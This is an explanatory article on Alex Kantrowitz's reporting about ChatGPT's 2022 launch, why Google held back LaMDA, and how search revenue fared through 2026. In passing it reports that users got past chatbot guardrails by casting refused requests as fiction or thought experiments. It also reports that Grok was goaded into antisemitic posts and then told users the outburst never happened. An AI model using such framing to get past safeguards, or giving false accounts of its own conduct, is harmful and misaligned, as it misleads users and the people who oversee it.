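# Alex Kantrowitz's coverage of ChatGPT's launch and the generative AI boom of 2022–2023

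## The first review of ChatGPT, December 2022

Alex Kantrowitz is a technology journalist who writes Big Technology, a newsletter about the largest technology companies, and hosts a podcast of the same name. He bought online ads for New York City's Economic Development Corp. and then sold advertising software before becoming a reporter, first at Ad Age and later at BuzzFeed News in San Francisco. His book *Always Day One* (April 2020), about how the tech giants operate internally, draws on 130 interviews, according to Roush (2020) in *Q&A*. He started the newsletter in July 2020, as Roush (2020) reported in *Tech reporter Kantrowitz launches Big Technology*.

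Advertising funded Big Technology from the start, and syndication came later. Kantrowitz told Morrissey (2022), in *Big Technology's Alex Kantrowitz on where tech goes next*, that Slate, TheWrap and other outlets could run his articles for a quarter or a third of what they would otherwise pay. By 1 November 2022, he had 93,000 subscribers and was planning a paid tier.

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public free of charge on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write and answer questions. OpenAI (2022) described the further training that made it conversational. People wrote sample dialogues, playing both user and assistant, and then ranked alternative replies from the chatbot. OpenAI used the rankings to build a scoring model and tuned the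 chatbot to score well.

Earlier chatbots had gone badly. Facebook opened Messenger to them in April 2016, and by September Messenger's chief, David Marcus, conceded that the idea "got really overhyped very, very quickly", as Engadget reported in *Facebook Messenger chief admits bot launch was 'overhyped'* (2016). Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, Tay, was posting Holocaust denial within hours of its debut in March 2016, and Microsoft took it down.

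### "The first good chatbot"

Kantrowitz's review, *OpenAI's New ChatGPT Might Be The First Good Chatbot* (2022), came out on Friday 2 December. He wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT "on Thursday", but it was released on Wednesday. The error remains in TheWrap's republished version, *Finally! OpenAI's New ChatGPT Might Be the First Good Chatbot*, while the version published a week later in the trade publication CMSWire has "Recently" instead. The date matters only as a reminder that Kantrowitz and everyone he quoted had had at most two days with ChatGPT.

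The review's headline includes the word "might", but the text does not. Kantrowitz called ChatGPT the first chatbot "enjoyable enough to speak with and useful enough to ask for information". Companies had built older bots for either enjoyment or usefulness. Microsoft had pitched its bots as fun companions, and Facebook wanted people to message a business instead of installing its app. Kantrowitz's evidence was his own experiments and the reactions of some delighted early users, including Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, who wrote "This is insane". The review includes nobody who tried ChatGPT and was unimpressed, although such people were easy to find that week.

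Kantrowitz's claim rests on a comparison with earlier products, which he knew from experience. Facebook had let him try M, its concierge service inside Messenger, while it was still testing the service on a small group in San Francisco (Luckerson, 2015). On Slate's podcast What Next: TBD, in remarks that Axios quoted in *How ChatGPT could disrupt the business of search* (2022), he recalled years of hearing from Meta, Google and Amazon that talking to computers was the future. "The actual products never really measured up," he said, and now "there is powerful tech here". Business Insider's *This is Facebook's new plan to get people talking to businesses* supports the first part of that assessment. It reported that a year after Mark Zuckerberg presented the Messenger bots, most of them still could not keep up a basic conversation.

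His account of how the old bots ended is slightly oversimplified, though. He wrote in the review that they were "so bad that people stopped using them". That fits the Messenger bots well enough, but Tay had the opposite problem, because people would not stop using it. And when Facebook closed M, Kantrowitz suggested in *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge* that the company had more pressing problems by then, such as fake news and election interference.

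He also liked the technology before ChatGPT came out. A month earlier, on Morrissey's podcast, The Rebooting Show, he had called OpenAI's image generator DALL-E "unbelievable", and he was already using it to illustrate his newsletter. That might explain the warmth of the review, but not its verdict, which others reached separately. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist with many worries about AI, called ChatGPT "quite simply, the best AI chatbot ever released to the general public" in *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT* (2022).

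Kantrowitz ended by predicting that ChatGPT would "perhaps" open the door to a new wave of chatbots, of the kind many people had once hoped for. That wave came quickly, with Google announcing its own chatbot, Bard, about two months later.

### Help with drafting

Kantrowitz saw ChatGPT's most immediate use as an aid to writing, and he gave three examples. He asked it to write a full-length version of his own article, and got one "with a much darker outlook". He also asked for a TED Talk in praise of sitting. ChatGPT produced a six-part outline that acknowledged sitting's bad reputation, then described its health benefits. He could easily picture someone delivering it on the TED stage. The third example came from Dave Lee, a Financial Times journalist who was due to interview someone on stage the next day about clean energy, which he did not usually cover. Lee had ChatGPT outline the interview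 and was impressed.

Kantrowitz wrote that most people did not want ChatGPT's output as a final product, but as "a helpful sketch of possibilities". OpenAI's GPT-3 had been producing fluent text since 2020, and he credited the conversational interface with making it so much easier to work on a speech or a blog post. Roose likewise told his readers that the technology was not strictly new, and that the novelty was a free, easy-to-use web page. A critical article in Communications of the ACM, a computing society's magazine, made a similar point, that ChatGPT was not particularly more intelligent than earlier versions of GPT-3 yet got attention on an unprecedented scale. If all three are right, the breakthrough of December 2022 was more in ease of use and access than in machine intelligence.

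The examples are easy ones, however. Mistakes in a talk praising sitting are unlikely to hurt anybody. Lee's case is more interesting, because a reporter learning an unfamiliar subject overnight would have trouble noticing a false statement. An outline of questions is fairly safe in that respect, but a briefing on the facts would not be. Kantrowitz mentioned ChatGPT's "glaringly wrong answers" a few paragraphs later, but he never connected the two observations.

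### The "Nazi test"

The most distinctive passage in the review concerns Hitler. Kantrowitz called his question "a typical test to see if a bot goes Nazi", and he had a particular reason to ask it because he had covered the Tay affair. In BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, he traced much of the damage to a "repeat after me" game that Microsoft had built in. One user tried and failed to draw an antisemitic remark out of Tay, then used the game to make it repeat one. Tay also learned from its conversations, so the abuse got worse as users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan joined in. When asked on public radio for the moral of the story, Kantrowitz said that anyone releasing a bot had to put filters on it: "Make sure it doesn't say heil Hitler" (transcript in WRVO's *Internet Trolls Turn A Computer Into A Nazi*, 2016).

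Kantrowitz asked ChatGPT what Hitler did well, and it refused to list anything. When he then offered the example that Hitler had built highways in Germany, ChatGPT replied that forced labor had built them. He called this "impressive, nuanced pushback I hadn't previously seen from chatbots".

The second step is the better test. A crude filter could produce the refusal by detecting Hitler's name and returning a stock sentence. To answer the remark about highways, the chatbot had to recognize that the user was making a point in Hitler's favor and find a fact that counted against it. OpenAI advertised both abilities in its announcement, where it wrote that ChatGPT could "challenge incorrect premises, and reject inappropriate requests". The exchange is therefore decent evidence that the training had produced something better than a list of banned words. Kantrowitz judged the reply by the position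 it took and did not mention checking the history.

We can learn almost nothing from a single exchange about how often ChatGPT would behave this way. A chatbot that went wrong on such questions one time in five would still pass a single trial four times out of five. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, one pass rules out only failure rates above 95 percent, and ruling out rates above 10 percent takes about thirty independent passes in a row. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT was sensitive to small changes in wording and to repeated attempts at the same prompt. Kantrowitz was also asking politely, whereas Tay had broken when a crowd worked together to break it.

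Other users ran harsher tests within days, and *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, collected some of the results. When one user asked ChatGPT for a short program to rate scientists by race and gender, it wrote one that favored only white men, though it had refused to praise Hitler's roads. The trainers had probably seen many questions about Hitler and few requests like this one, but this is a guess.

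Roose also asked ChatGPT a Nazi question, "Who is the best Nazi?", and got a scolding reply. But he and Kantrowitz disagreed about how opinionated it was. Kantrowitz wrote that ChatGPT, unlike some blander predecessors, "will actually take stances". Roose found it hard to get a strong opinion from it on charged political debates, and usually received an evenhanded summary of each side. Roose's description seems safer, because the only stance Kantrowitz reported in any detail was on Hitler, and condemning Hitler does not show that a chatbot will take sides on questions people still argue about.

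In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly failed the same test on X, formerly Twitter. It named Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate", and neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok. xAI said it was removing the posts, and unveiled Grok 4 the next day. The Intercept reported that when a user then asked Grok 4 to name in one word the group primarily responsible for mass migration to the West, it answered "Jews."

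Users had plainly provoked Tay, but the blame is harder to assign with Grok. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said the bigger question was whether mass prodding by users had caused the rants or whether the company's own instructions had been flawed all along. The headline of the article that quoted him, The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025), points toward the instructions. Grok in 2025 was much more capable than ChatGPT had been in 2022, yet it did worse on the question Kantrowitz had asked. Better language models don't automatically behave decently on this subject. A company has to train for that behavior and can also undo it, so the pass Kantrowitz recorded applies only to OpenAI's product in a particular week. His 2016 advice that whoever releases a bot should put filters on it has held up better than his admiration in 2022.

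### The flaws he listed

Kantrowitz covered ChatGPT's defects in one short paragraph near the end, plus a sentence on the limits of its knowledge where he discussed whether it might one day compete with search engines. His list was accurate, and the defects on it have since fared quite differently from one another.

Two of these problems were temporary. ChatGPT kept going down because so many people wanted to use it; more than a million signed up in the first five days. Its knowledge also stopped in 2021, which made it "useless for current-day queries". He listed separately that it "won't take the bait" on the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as if it were being reticent, but ChatGPT could not have known about the collapse, which had happened only weeks before. Chatbots can now search the web, so the complaint about outdated knowledge has dated more than any other in the review.

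Kantrowitz's only comment on misinformation was that ChatGPT "admits" people can use it to produce some. He was right, but ChatGPT's own statement was odd evidence. A chatbot generates statements about itself by the same process as its other statements, and Kantrowitz had just warned that some of those were glaringly wrong.

Kantrowitz also noted that AI professionals had gotten past some of ChatGPT's guardrails, the training and filters meant to stop harmful answers, usually by presenting a refused request as fiction or a thought experiment. Roose described the same methods and predicted that future releases would "almost certainly close these loopholes". Kantrowitz made no such prediction, and Grok's behavior when goaded in 2025 shows that he was wise not to.

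Other writers that week treated ChatGPT's wrong answers as the main story. *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, lists some of the coverage. Mike Pearl in Mashable found ChatGPT "amazing, creative, and totally wrong", and Ian Bogost in The Atlantic advised readers to treat it as a toy. On the Monday after the review, Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, temporarily barred answers from ChatGPT because its moderators could not keep up with the bad ones. OpenAI had explained in its announcement why wrong answers were hard to fix. The last stage of training had no source of truth to check replies against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. The human trainers also wrote example answers from their own knowledge, which did not always match what the model had learned.

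The company also warned that ChatGPT might claim not to know an answer, then get it right when the question was slightly reworded. Chatbots were still giving wrong answers in 2025. About two months before its July outburst, Grok cast doubt on whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews. In the days after the outburst, it told users that the outburst had never happened, as The Intercept reported. xAI blamed the earlier answer on an "unauthorized modification", so it is poor evidence about ordinary errors. Grok's denial of the outburst is closer to what Kantrowitz meant by "glaringly wrong", since anyone who had seen the posts could tell that it was false.

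## Why Google had not released a chatbot first

Wrong answers were also part of Kantrowitz's explanation, published a week after his review, for why ChatGPT had come from OpenAI and not Google. Google had announced LaMDA, a conversational language model, in 2021, and had spent years promoting conversational search, in which people ask a chatbot a question and read its answer instead of choosing from a list of links. In *Why Google Missed ChatGPT*, Kantrowitz (2022) argued that the company had comparable technology and had decided not to release it. He also claimed LaMDA was the better chatbot, but the evidence for that is much weaker than for his first claim.

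### The reasons he gave

TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, a republication of the same article, contains the full argument. Kantrowitz began with Gaurav Nemade, a former Google product manager and the first to run LaMDA, who told him that the company thought a lot about what could damage its reputation and that its leaders "lean on the side of conservatism".

Another reason was that chatbots were often wrong and presented their answers "with undeserved confidence". This was a particular problem for a company whose business was helping people find correct answers. It was also closely tied to the worry about reputation, since confident mistakes were one of the most likely ways for a chatbot to embarrass Google.

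The last reason was money. Google makes its money when people click on ads beside search results, and Kantrowitz thought ads would fit badly into a conversation. Getting a reply followed immediately by a pitch to go somewhere else "feels slimy, and unhelpful", he wrote. Google had little incentive to move people away from ordinary search until it worked out how to make money from chatbots.

To support this, he quoted Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, who had been on Big Technology Podcast that week. Levie cited *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Clayton Christensen's book about how well-run companies lose their markets. In Christensen's account, an established company neglects a new technology because its existing product earns more. Each decision to protect that product is sensible on its own, but a newcomer with nothing to protect then brings the new technology to market.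 Levie applied this to Google, saying that someone who just gets the answer has less need to click around the web, and so less need to return to Google.

The problem Levie raised is worse for Google than the one Kantrowitz described. Kantrowitz's problem was where to put the ads, which a new ad format would solve. But if people search less, as Levie suggested, a new format only helps with the searches that remain.

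### What his sources could know

Neither of the two former Google employees in the article was at the company when ChatGPT came out. Nemade worked on the chatbot only until 2020, according to a March 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation, which Fox Business republished as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. He therefore knew the project's early years firsthand, but could offer only a general sense of how Google behaved in 2022.

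The other was Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google had dismissed in the summer of 2022 for breaching its confidentiality policy. He had published his conversations with LaMDA and, according to Fortune (2023), had compared it to a seven- or eight-year-old who happened to know physics, and believed it was sentient. In September 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that LaMDA was "not sentient by any stretch of the imagination" (Robison, 2022, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says ‘broken’ Google Voice assistant proves that A.I*). Lemoine had talked to LaMDA at length, as few people outside Google had, but his belief that it was sentient made him likely to rate it highly.

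Levie was an outsider offering an analysis, so the article has no inside source for the advertising reason. Kantrowitz still stated it as firmly as the other two.

Kantrowitz interviewed Nemade again in October 2023, for the first episode of a podcast series called Big Tech War Stories. In *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Kantrowitz reported that Nemade attributed Google's delay to public relations and the memory of Microsoft's Tay. PR was "always top of mind for leaders" at Google, Nemade said. He thought OpenAI hardly cared about PR and would release something it considered reasonable, accept the criticism and then work with its users. He was convinced that Google would have kept holding back the technology if OpenAI had not forced it to act. The 2022 article never mentions Tay, which is a little surprising because Kantrowitz had reported on it himself.

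### How the explanation compares with later accounts

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, made a similar argument about reputation at a staff meeting the same week as the article. Employees asked whether ChatGPT was a missed opportunity. Dean answered that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a startup if it gave people wrong information, and that factual accuracy was especially important in anything resembling search. CNBC reported the exchange, and Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* reproduces much of it.

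Executives explaining a delay to their own staff have an obvious reason to call it prudence. Three years later, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave a less flattering account. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford, Brin (2025) said Google had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", and he presented this as a mistake.

The Journal's investigation gives the most detail on how the refusals happened. Two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had developed the chatbot, first called Meena and later LaMDA. They asked Google to give outside researchers access, tried to get the chatbot into Google Assistant, and later asked for a public demo. Executives repeatedly turned them down, at least once because the program did not meet company standards for safety and fairness. Pichai personally asked the pair to stay but did not promise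 a release, and they left in late 2021 to found their own chatbot company. Some of this is not independent of Kantrowitz's reporting, because Nemade was the Journal's named source for one of the early refusals. But the paper also relied on other current and former employees, who gave similar accounts.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and a wrong answer soon proved expensive. Bard made a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope in a promotional demo, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell sharply, as Fortune (2023) reported. Some of the fall probably reflected fear of competition from Microsoft, which was adding OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine that same week. Still, ChatGPT had been making similar mistakes in public for two months, with little visible harm to OpenAI.

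The advertising reason is harder to confirm. The Journal's sources said that executives worried about the search-advertising business, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. But the executives feared the damage a public demo might do, which is at least partly the reputation argument again. Lost ad sales also cannot explain why Google would not let a few outside researchers try the chatbot, since a trial that small would not have noticeably reduced the number of searches.

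The best inside support for this reason comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, the AI lab Google bought. He recalled that about half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics" who thought the chatbot would never be safe, would always make things up and would "undermine our search business". The other half saw it as the future of search. Suleyman wanted to launch LaMDA and now runs Microsoft's AI division, so he has some interest in making Google look timid. It is also unclear when he left Google. ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*, which reported his remarks, says he still worked there when ChatGPT launched, but also that he started his next company, Inflection AI, several months earlier. Either way, he had seen the internal argument. He mentioned the wrong answers and the threat to search, but not Google's reputation or the difficulty of placing ads in a conversation.

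Pichai gave his fullest account in an interview on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison of the payments company Stripe. PPC Land, a marketing news site, dates the interview to 7 April 2026. Pichai agreed that Google had conceived the same product, LaMDA, and that a company used to measuring search quality so closely had set a higher bar for release. PPC Land's summary credits him with calling ChatGPT's debut "a buried launch", but in the transcript his interviewer Elad Gil says it.

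But Pichai added that the LaMDA he saw was "a lot more toxic" and that Google did not yet have a version that had completed reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on ranked replies that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time", he said. In 2022 it had offered LaMDA in a deliberately constrained form through an app called AI Test Kitchen. Kantrowitz's article leaves out Pichai's explanation, and its statement that LaMDA "remains in research mode" omits the app.

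By Pichai's account, Google was holding back an unfinished product rather than refusing to release a finished one. The difference is smaller than it looks, because Google could have chosen to finish the product sooner. Brin made much the same point when he complained that the company had underinvested in computing power and had not taken its own research seriously enough. Pichai is also defending his own decision more than three years later.

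Pichai conceded one oversight. OpenAI could watch its models improve at programming through its work with GitHub, the code-hosting site, and the jumps were probably more obvious there than in ordinary language. "I think maybe there was a signal we were missing," he said. Kantrowitz had written that Google's failure "isn't a simple matter of a blind spot", which doesn't rule out an oversight like this one. But Pichai's admission suggests that Kantrowitz gave Google slightly too much credit for knowing what it had.

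Lemoine may have been part of the reason. He told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022, then decided against it when his claims about sentience began to cause controversy inside the company. Pichai remembers Google launching AI Test Kitchen at that conference. Perhaps Google dropped a more open release and kept the constrained one, but neither man has said so.

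Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, which is good evidence that it could have released a chatbot earlier. The main change was that it now had a competitor. The accuracy problem remained. Tools built on LaMDA had been recommending restaurants that didn't exist, and Google's vice president of search, Elizabeth Reid, was still comparing such models to a child who makes up a plausible answer. Google told the Journal that there was now a lot of excitement and it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

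### Was LaMDA better than ChatGPT?

Kantrowitz wrote that LaMDA "is a more capable bot than ChatGPT", without attributing the judgment to anyone. Lemoine went further and said it "would smoke ChatGPT". Neither described putting the same questions to both chatbots. Nemade had left the project two years before ChatGPT existed, and Lemoine was comparing ChatGPT, then nine days old, with his memory of LaMDA.

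Other people who knew LaMDA were more restrained. Pichai and Dean told employees in December 2022 that Google had similar capabilities. Suleyman called LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT" and "incredible", but in those remarks he did not say which was better. By October 2023, Kantrowitz was describing Google's chatbot as "equal — and perhaps better".

Bard's release went badly for Google. Engadget's *Google Bard is switching to a more 'capable' language model, CEO confirms* reported that users found its answers less knowledgeable and less detailed than those of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing. Most published comparisons favored OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Google Bard gets logic update and more capable language models*. Pichai did not really dispute this, saying Google had put "a souped-up Civic" into a race with more powerful cars, a remark quoted in AI Business' *Google to Boost Capabilities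 of its Bard Chatbot*.

This is weak evidence about the LaMDA that Lemoine had talked to, because Bard did not run on it. Pichai's announcement, Google's *An important next step on our AI journey*, said the company was starting with a "much smaller model" that needed significantly less computing power and could therefore serve more people. At the public launch, Google's *Try Bard and share your feedback* again described the model as a "lightweight and optimized version of LaMDA". Bard's rivals had also improved. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in the same month that Bard opened to the public, and Bing was already using it. A comparison of Bard with Bing in March 2023 therefore gave very little evidence of how full-size LaMDA would have done against ChatGPT in December 2022.

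There are still reasons to doubt that LaMDA was superior. To improve Bard, Google switched to PaLM, a different model it had revealed in April 2022, rather than to the full-size LaMDA. In early April 2023, Fortune (2023) described that upgrade as recent. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, while LaMDA had 137 billion and OpenAI's older GPT-3 had 175 billion. Parameter counts are a crude guide to quality, but if Google did have a model stronger than ChatGPT in December 2022, it was more likely PaLM than LaMDA.

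Outside writers who tried a writing tool based on one of Google's language models were not very impressed either. Fortune (2023) reported that, when used to write or rewrite text, the tool produced dull sentences full of clichés and showed some gender bias. This was not a direct comparison with ChatGPT, whose prose was also criticized.

Whether Kantrowitz's claim holds depends largely on what "capable" means. A model can hold a richer conversation than its rival and still be a worse chatbot if it produces abusive replies more often or is worse at doing what people ask. Pichai described LaMDA as more toxic and without the full feedback training, which fits that possibility and counts against the claim if Kantrowitz meant a product the public could have used. If he meant only the underlying model, the question is still open, and the evidence supports little more than "similar", the word from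 the December staff meeting.

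## Predictions about Google Search and what happened

Kantrowitz was calmer than many people about what ChatGPT would do to Google's search engine because he believed Google had a better chatbot in reserve. He made several remarks on the subject in the ten days after ChatGPT's release, but only a few of them were forecasts.

### The calls of December 2022

In his review, which TheWrap republished, Kantrowitz wrote that ChatGPT could already replace Google for some things, such as tutorials and travel tips. He thought it "could be a competitive threat to search engines" if it started crawling the web.

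A week later, in his article on Google and LaMDA, he called the threat "somewhat limited" for now, because ChatGPT had outdated knowledge, no internet access and no ads. It might take some queries from Google, but it would not bring a $1.2 trillion company close to collapse, "at least as presently constituted". In the version on TheWrap, he wrote that connecting ChatGPT to the internet "could push Google to bring its own product to market". He added that people who had seen Google's chatbot technology expected Google to win once it got involved, though he quoted only one of them, Lemoine, on this point.

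He made his firmest forecast on the podcast What Next: TBD, in remarks quoted in Mollman's (2022) *ChatGPT gained 1 million users in under a week*. He said of ChatGPT, "It's not going to replace search." Without predicting such a loss, he added that even 5 percent of Google's market share would be "a huge number". He also doubted that Google would be "a laggard for too long", and he thought it could wait because it faced no immediate threat.

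Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail, was far more alarmed. On 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, he tweeted that Google "may be only a year or two away from total disruption". He wrote that AI would eliminate the page of search results, where Google makes most of its money, and that Google could not fully deploy its own AI without destroying the most valuable part of its business. Hearing (2023) reported the tweet two months later in *Gmail creator predicts A.I. bots like ChatGPT will destroy search engines*, a headline that replaced Buchheit's "may" with "will".

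Google's revenue was still growing when Buchheit's two years ended at the end of 2024, so he was wrong about the timing. He expected an AI to take over the search bar, use the old search engine in the background to gather links, and summarize them for the user. He was much more accurate about this design, and Google has since built something very close to it.

### Google moved before ChatGPT went online

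Web access for ChatGPT might well have forced Google to respond, as Kantrowitz suggested, but Google announced Bard in February 2023, when ChatGPT still had no internet access. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT's popularity had led Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu to rush chatbots to market.

Microsoft, however, unveiled a new Bing built on OpenAI's models the day after Google's announcement. It hoped to gain ground on Google by being first with conversational answers, as Bass (2023) reported. OpenAI itself let some paying customers browse the web through ChatGPT in spring 2023 and built web search into the chatbot in October 2024.

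The forecast that Google would not lag "for too long" was right in that Google opened a chatbot to the public within four months, but a competitive one took much longer. Kantrowitz (2025), in *How Google Pulled Off Its Stunning, Rapid-Fire AI Turnaround*, wrote that Google's slow start "turned borderline catastrophic in 2024", when its products generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis and told users to eat rocks. He declared the recovery complete only in November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's launch. By then, Google's Gemini 3 model had reached the top of LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told colleagues that Google had surpassed OpenAI in some areas.

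A smaller guess from December 2022 did badly. Kantrowitz thought ChatGPT would absorb criticism that would otherwise have hit Google, and that its mistakes would teach people to treat chatbots with skepticism, which would make it safer for Google to follow. Investors were not so forgiving of Bard, and the fall in Google's shares came to 8 percent in a day, according to Nylen (2025), in *Will AI disrupt Google’s dominance of search?*

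The people who expected Google to win have not been proved right yet, though their prediction looks better than it did in 2023. In August 2026, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at more than 1 billion weekly users. Two months later, Pichai said the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), which does not give the period over which Google counted them. If Google's count is monthly, ChatGPT is still well ahead. EMARKETER's *Google seeks to reinvent search as AI competition intensifies with OpenAI* cites the research firm's March 2026 forecast that Google's chatbots would almost draw level with ChatGPT by the end of the year and overtake it in early 2027. Lemoine had expected Google to win easily, not to be in a close race four years later with a different model.

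### Why market share is a poor test

Bing gave the first evidence on whether AI could take searches away from Google. Microsoft said at the launch that one point of market share would be worth $2 billion in revenue. At that rate five points would be worth about $10 billion, so Kantrowitz was right to call it a huge number. But Microsoft did not gain even one point. The analytics firm StatCounter put Bing at 3 percent of the world market in both January and July 2023, according to the Benton Institute's *Even AI Hasn’t Helped Microsoft’s Bing Chip Away at Google’s Search Dominance* (2023). Search Engine Land's *The new Bing has failed to take any market share from Google* (2023) noted that Microsoft disputed data of this kind.

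Google's search share fell only from 92 percent in November 2022 to about 90 percent in April 2026, according to Disconnect's *Google is its own worst enemy*, a commentary critical of the company. Its writer concludes that ChatGPT was never the major threat to Google's share that some people claimed.

That is correct, but these figures compare search engines only with one another, so they leave out questions that people ask ChatGPT instead of Google. If Google gets 910 of every 1,000 searches, and chatbots then take a tenth of the searches from Google and a tenth from its rivals, Google loses 91 searches but still has 819 of the remaining 900, or 91 percent. It could even lose half of its searches without its share changing, if its rivals lost half of theirs too.

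Kantrowitz's 5 percent remark was about questions moving from Google to a chatbot, which this measure cannot detect. The two-point drop is therefore consistent with Google losing 2 percent of its searches to ChatGPT, 20 percent, or none.

Other evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Eddie Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen over the previous two months, for the first time in more than 20 years. He blamed AI services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7 percent that day, according to OODA Loop's *AI's Threat to Google Just Got Real*. Cue knew Safari's numbers, but Apple also had a reason to describe the search market as increasingly competitive, because Google pays Apple to be Safari's default search engine and the court was deciding whether those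 payments could continue.

Data from the traffic-measurement company Similarweb, however, suggests that few people had given up Google. *Google vs. OpenAI*, by the marketing agency Silverback Strategies, reports Similarweb's finding that 95 percent of ChatGPT's users also visited Google, while only 14 percent of Google's users visited ChatGPT. But someone who asked ChatGPT nine questions and Google one would count as a user of both, so the overlap does not show how many questions had moved to ChatGPT.

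The perceived threat also helped Google in its antitrust case. The judge had ruled that Google illegally monopolized search, but he left its business largely alone, partly because he expected AI to bring it new competition, according to Nylen.

### Growth through 2024 and 2025

In July 2024, Kantrowitz wrote in TheWrap's *Surprisingly, Google Is Thriving In The GenAI Era*, "If not dead, Google was supposed to be in a tailspin by now." Instead, its revenue had risen 15 percent in the first quarter and 14 percent in the second, and its shares had outperformed Microsoft's over the previous year. As of February, Google had 91 percent of the search market and Bing had less than 4 percent.

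Those revenue figures cover the whole company, including its cloud business and YouTube, so they are only indirect evidence about search. The market-share figures have the limitation described above. Kantrowitz's best evidence was about people's habits. Perplexity, the leading AI search engine at the time, ranked 60th among productivity apps in the US, behind a printer app. OpenAI had just introduced a search engine, SearchGPT, and a Google employee told him that "the uber-reactive phase has passed".

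He hedged the piece with "at least not yet" and warned that the technology was moving fast. That was sensible, because his claim that AI search as a category "simply hasn't developed yet" was soon out of date. Much of AI search then developed inside Google, whose AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, had 1 billion monthly users by mid-2026, according to EMARKETER.

By November 2025, Kantrowitz had direct figures for search revenue, which reached $56.56 billion in the third quarter, up 15 percent from a year earlier. He attributed much of the turnaround to a reorganization. In 2023, Google had merged its two AI research groups into Google DeepMind, which Pichai made the company's "engine room", building the core models for Search, Gmail and the other products. One Google employee told Kantrowitz that hundreds of engineers had moved there from Search. Search came under a single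 leader, Elizabeth Reid, whose team cut back the reviews that had slowed it down. Google had earlier held back LaMDA out of caution, but now, the employee said, "lots of processes and lots of reviews just didn't happen anymore."

This account of Google's internal workings relies largely on that one employee and a source at a rival AI lab, both unnamed. The improvement in Google's models is publicly documented, but there is less evidence that the reorganization caused it.

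### The slowdown of 2026

Growth in Google's search revenue kept accelerating into 2026 and then slowed. *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration* (Southern, 2026) reported that revenue rose 17 percent from a year earlier in the second quarter, to $63.27 billion, the first slowdown after four quarters of acceleration. In the third quarter it rose 12 percent, to $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua. That was only $80 million more than in the second quarter, compared with an increase of more than $2 billion between the same quarters of 2025.

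Meanwhile, Pichai said that the number of Google searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. But AI Mode's conversational format encourages follow-up questions, and if Google counts each one as a search, AI Mode will raise the total without bringing in new users.

Google gave several reasons for its slower search growth, including that AI Mode earns less than ordinary search, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, judged all but one of these reasons temporary. The news sent Alphabet's shares down about 12.6 percent on 29 October, erasing nearly $500 billion of market value, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*.

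Some commentary overstated the threat AI poses to Google's ad business. Landymore (2026), in *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, argued that people who get an answer from AI never scroll down to the ads, so fewer people see and click them. But *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), citing Alphabet's filing, reports that ad clicks rose 8 percent in the quarter and the average price of a click rose 4 percent. Together, these increases amount to about 12 percent, the same as the growth in search revenue. People may well be clicking on fewer ads per search, but total clicks are still rising.

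Landymore, citing The New York Times, also noted that search advertising had fallen below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. The drop is less serious than it sounds because Google's cloud revenue had doubled in a year. Without that increase, search would have made up about 57 percent of the total.

His stronger evidence came from advertisers. Marshall Evans, who places search ads for small businesses, had cut one client's search ad spending from $2,000 a month to $500 and moved the money to streaming services and Reddit. One client doesn't show a trend, but if many small advertisers did the same, it would cause the kind of slowdown Google reported.

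In December 2022, Kantrowitz wrote that ads fit awkwardly into a conversation. That problem eventually reached Google's search business, but it came from Google's own chatbot rather than ChatGPT. Buchheit had predicted this too, although "destroying" is still much too strong a word for a business growing at 12 percent a year.

### Why Google held up

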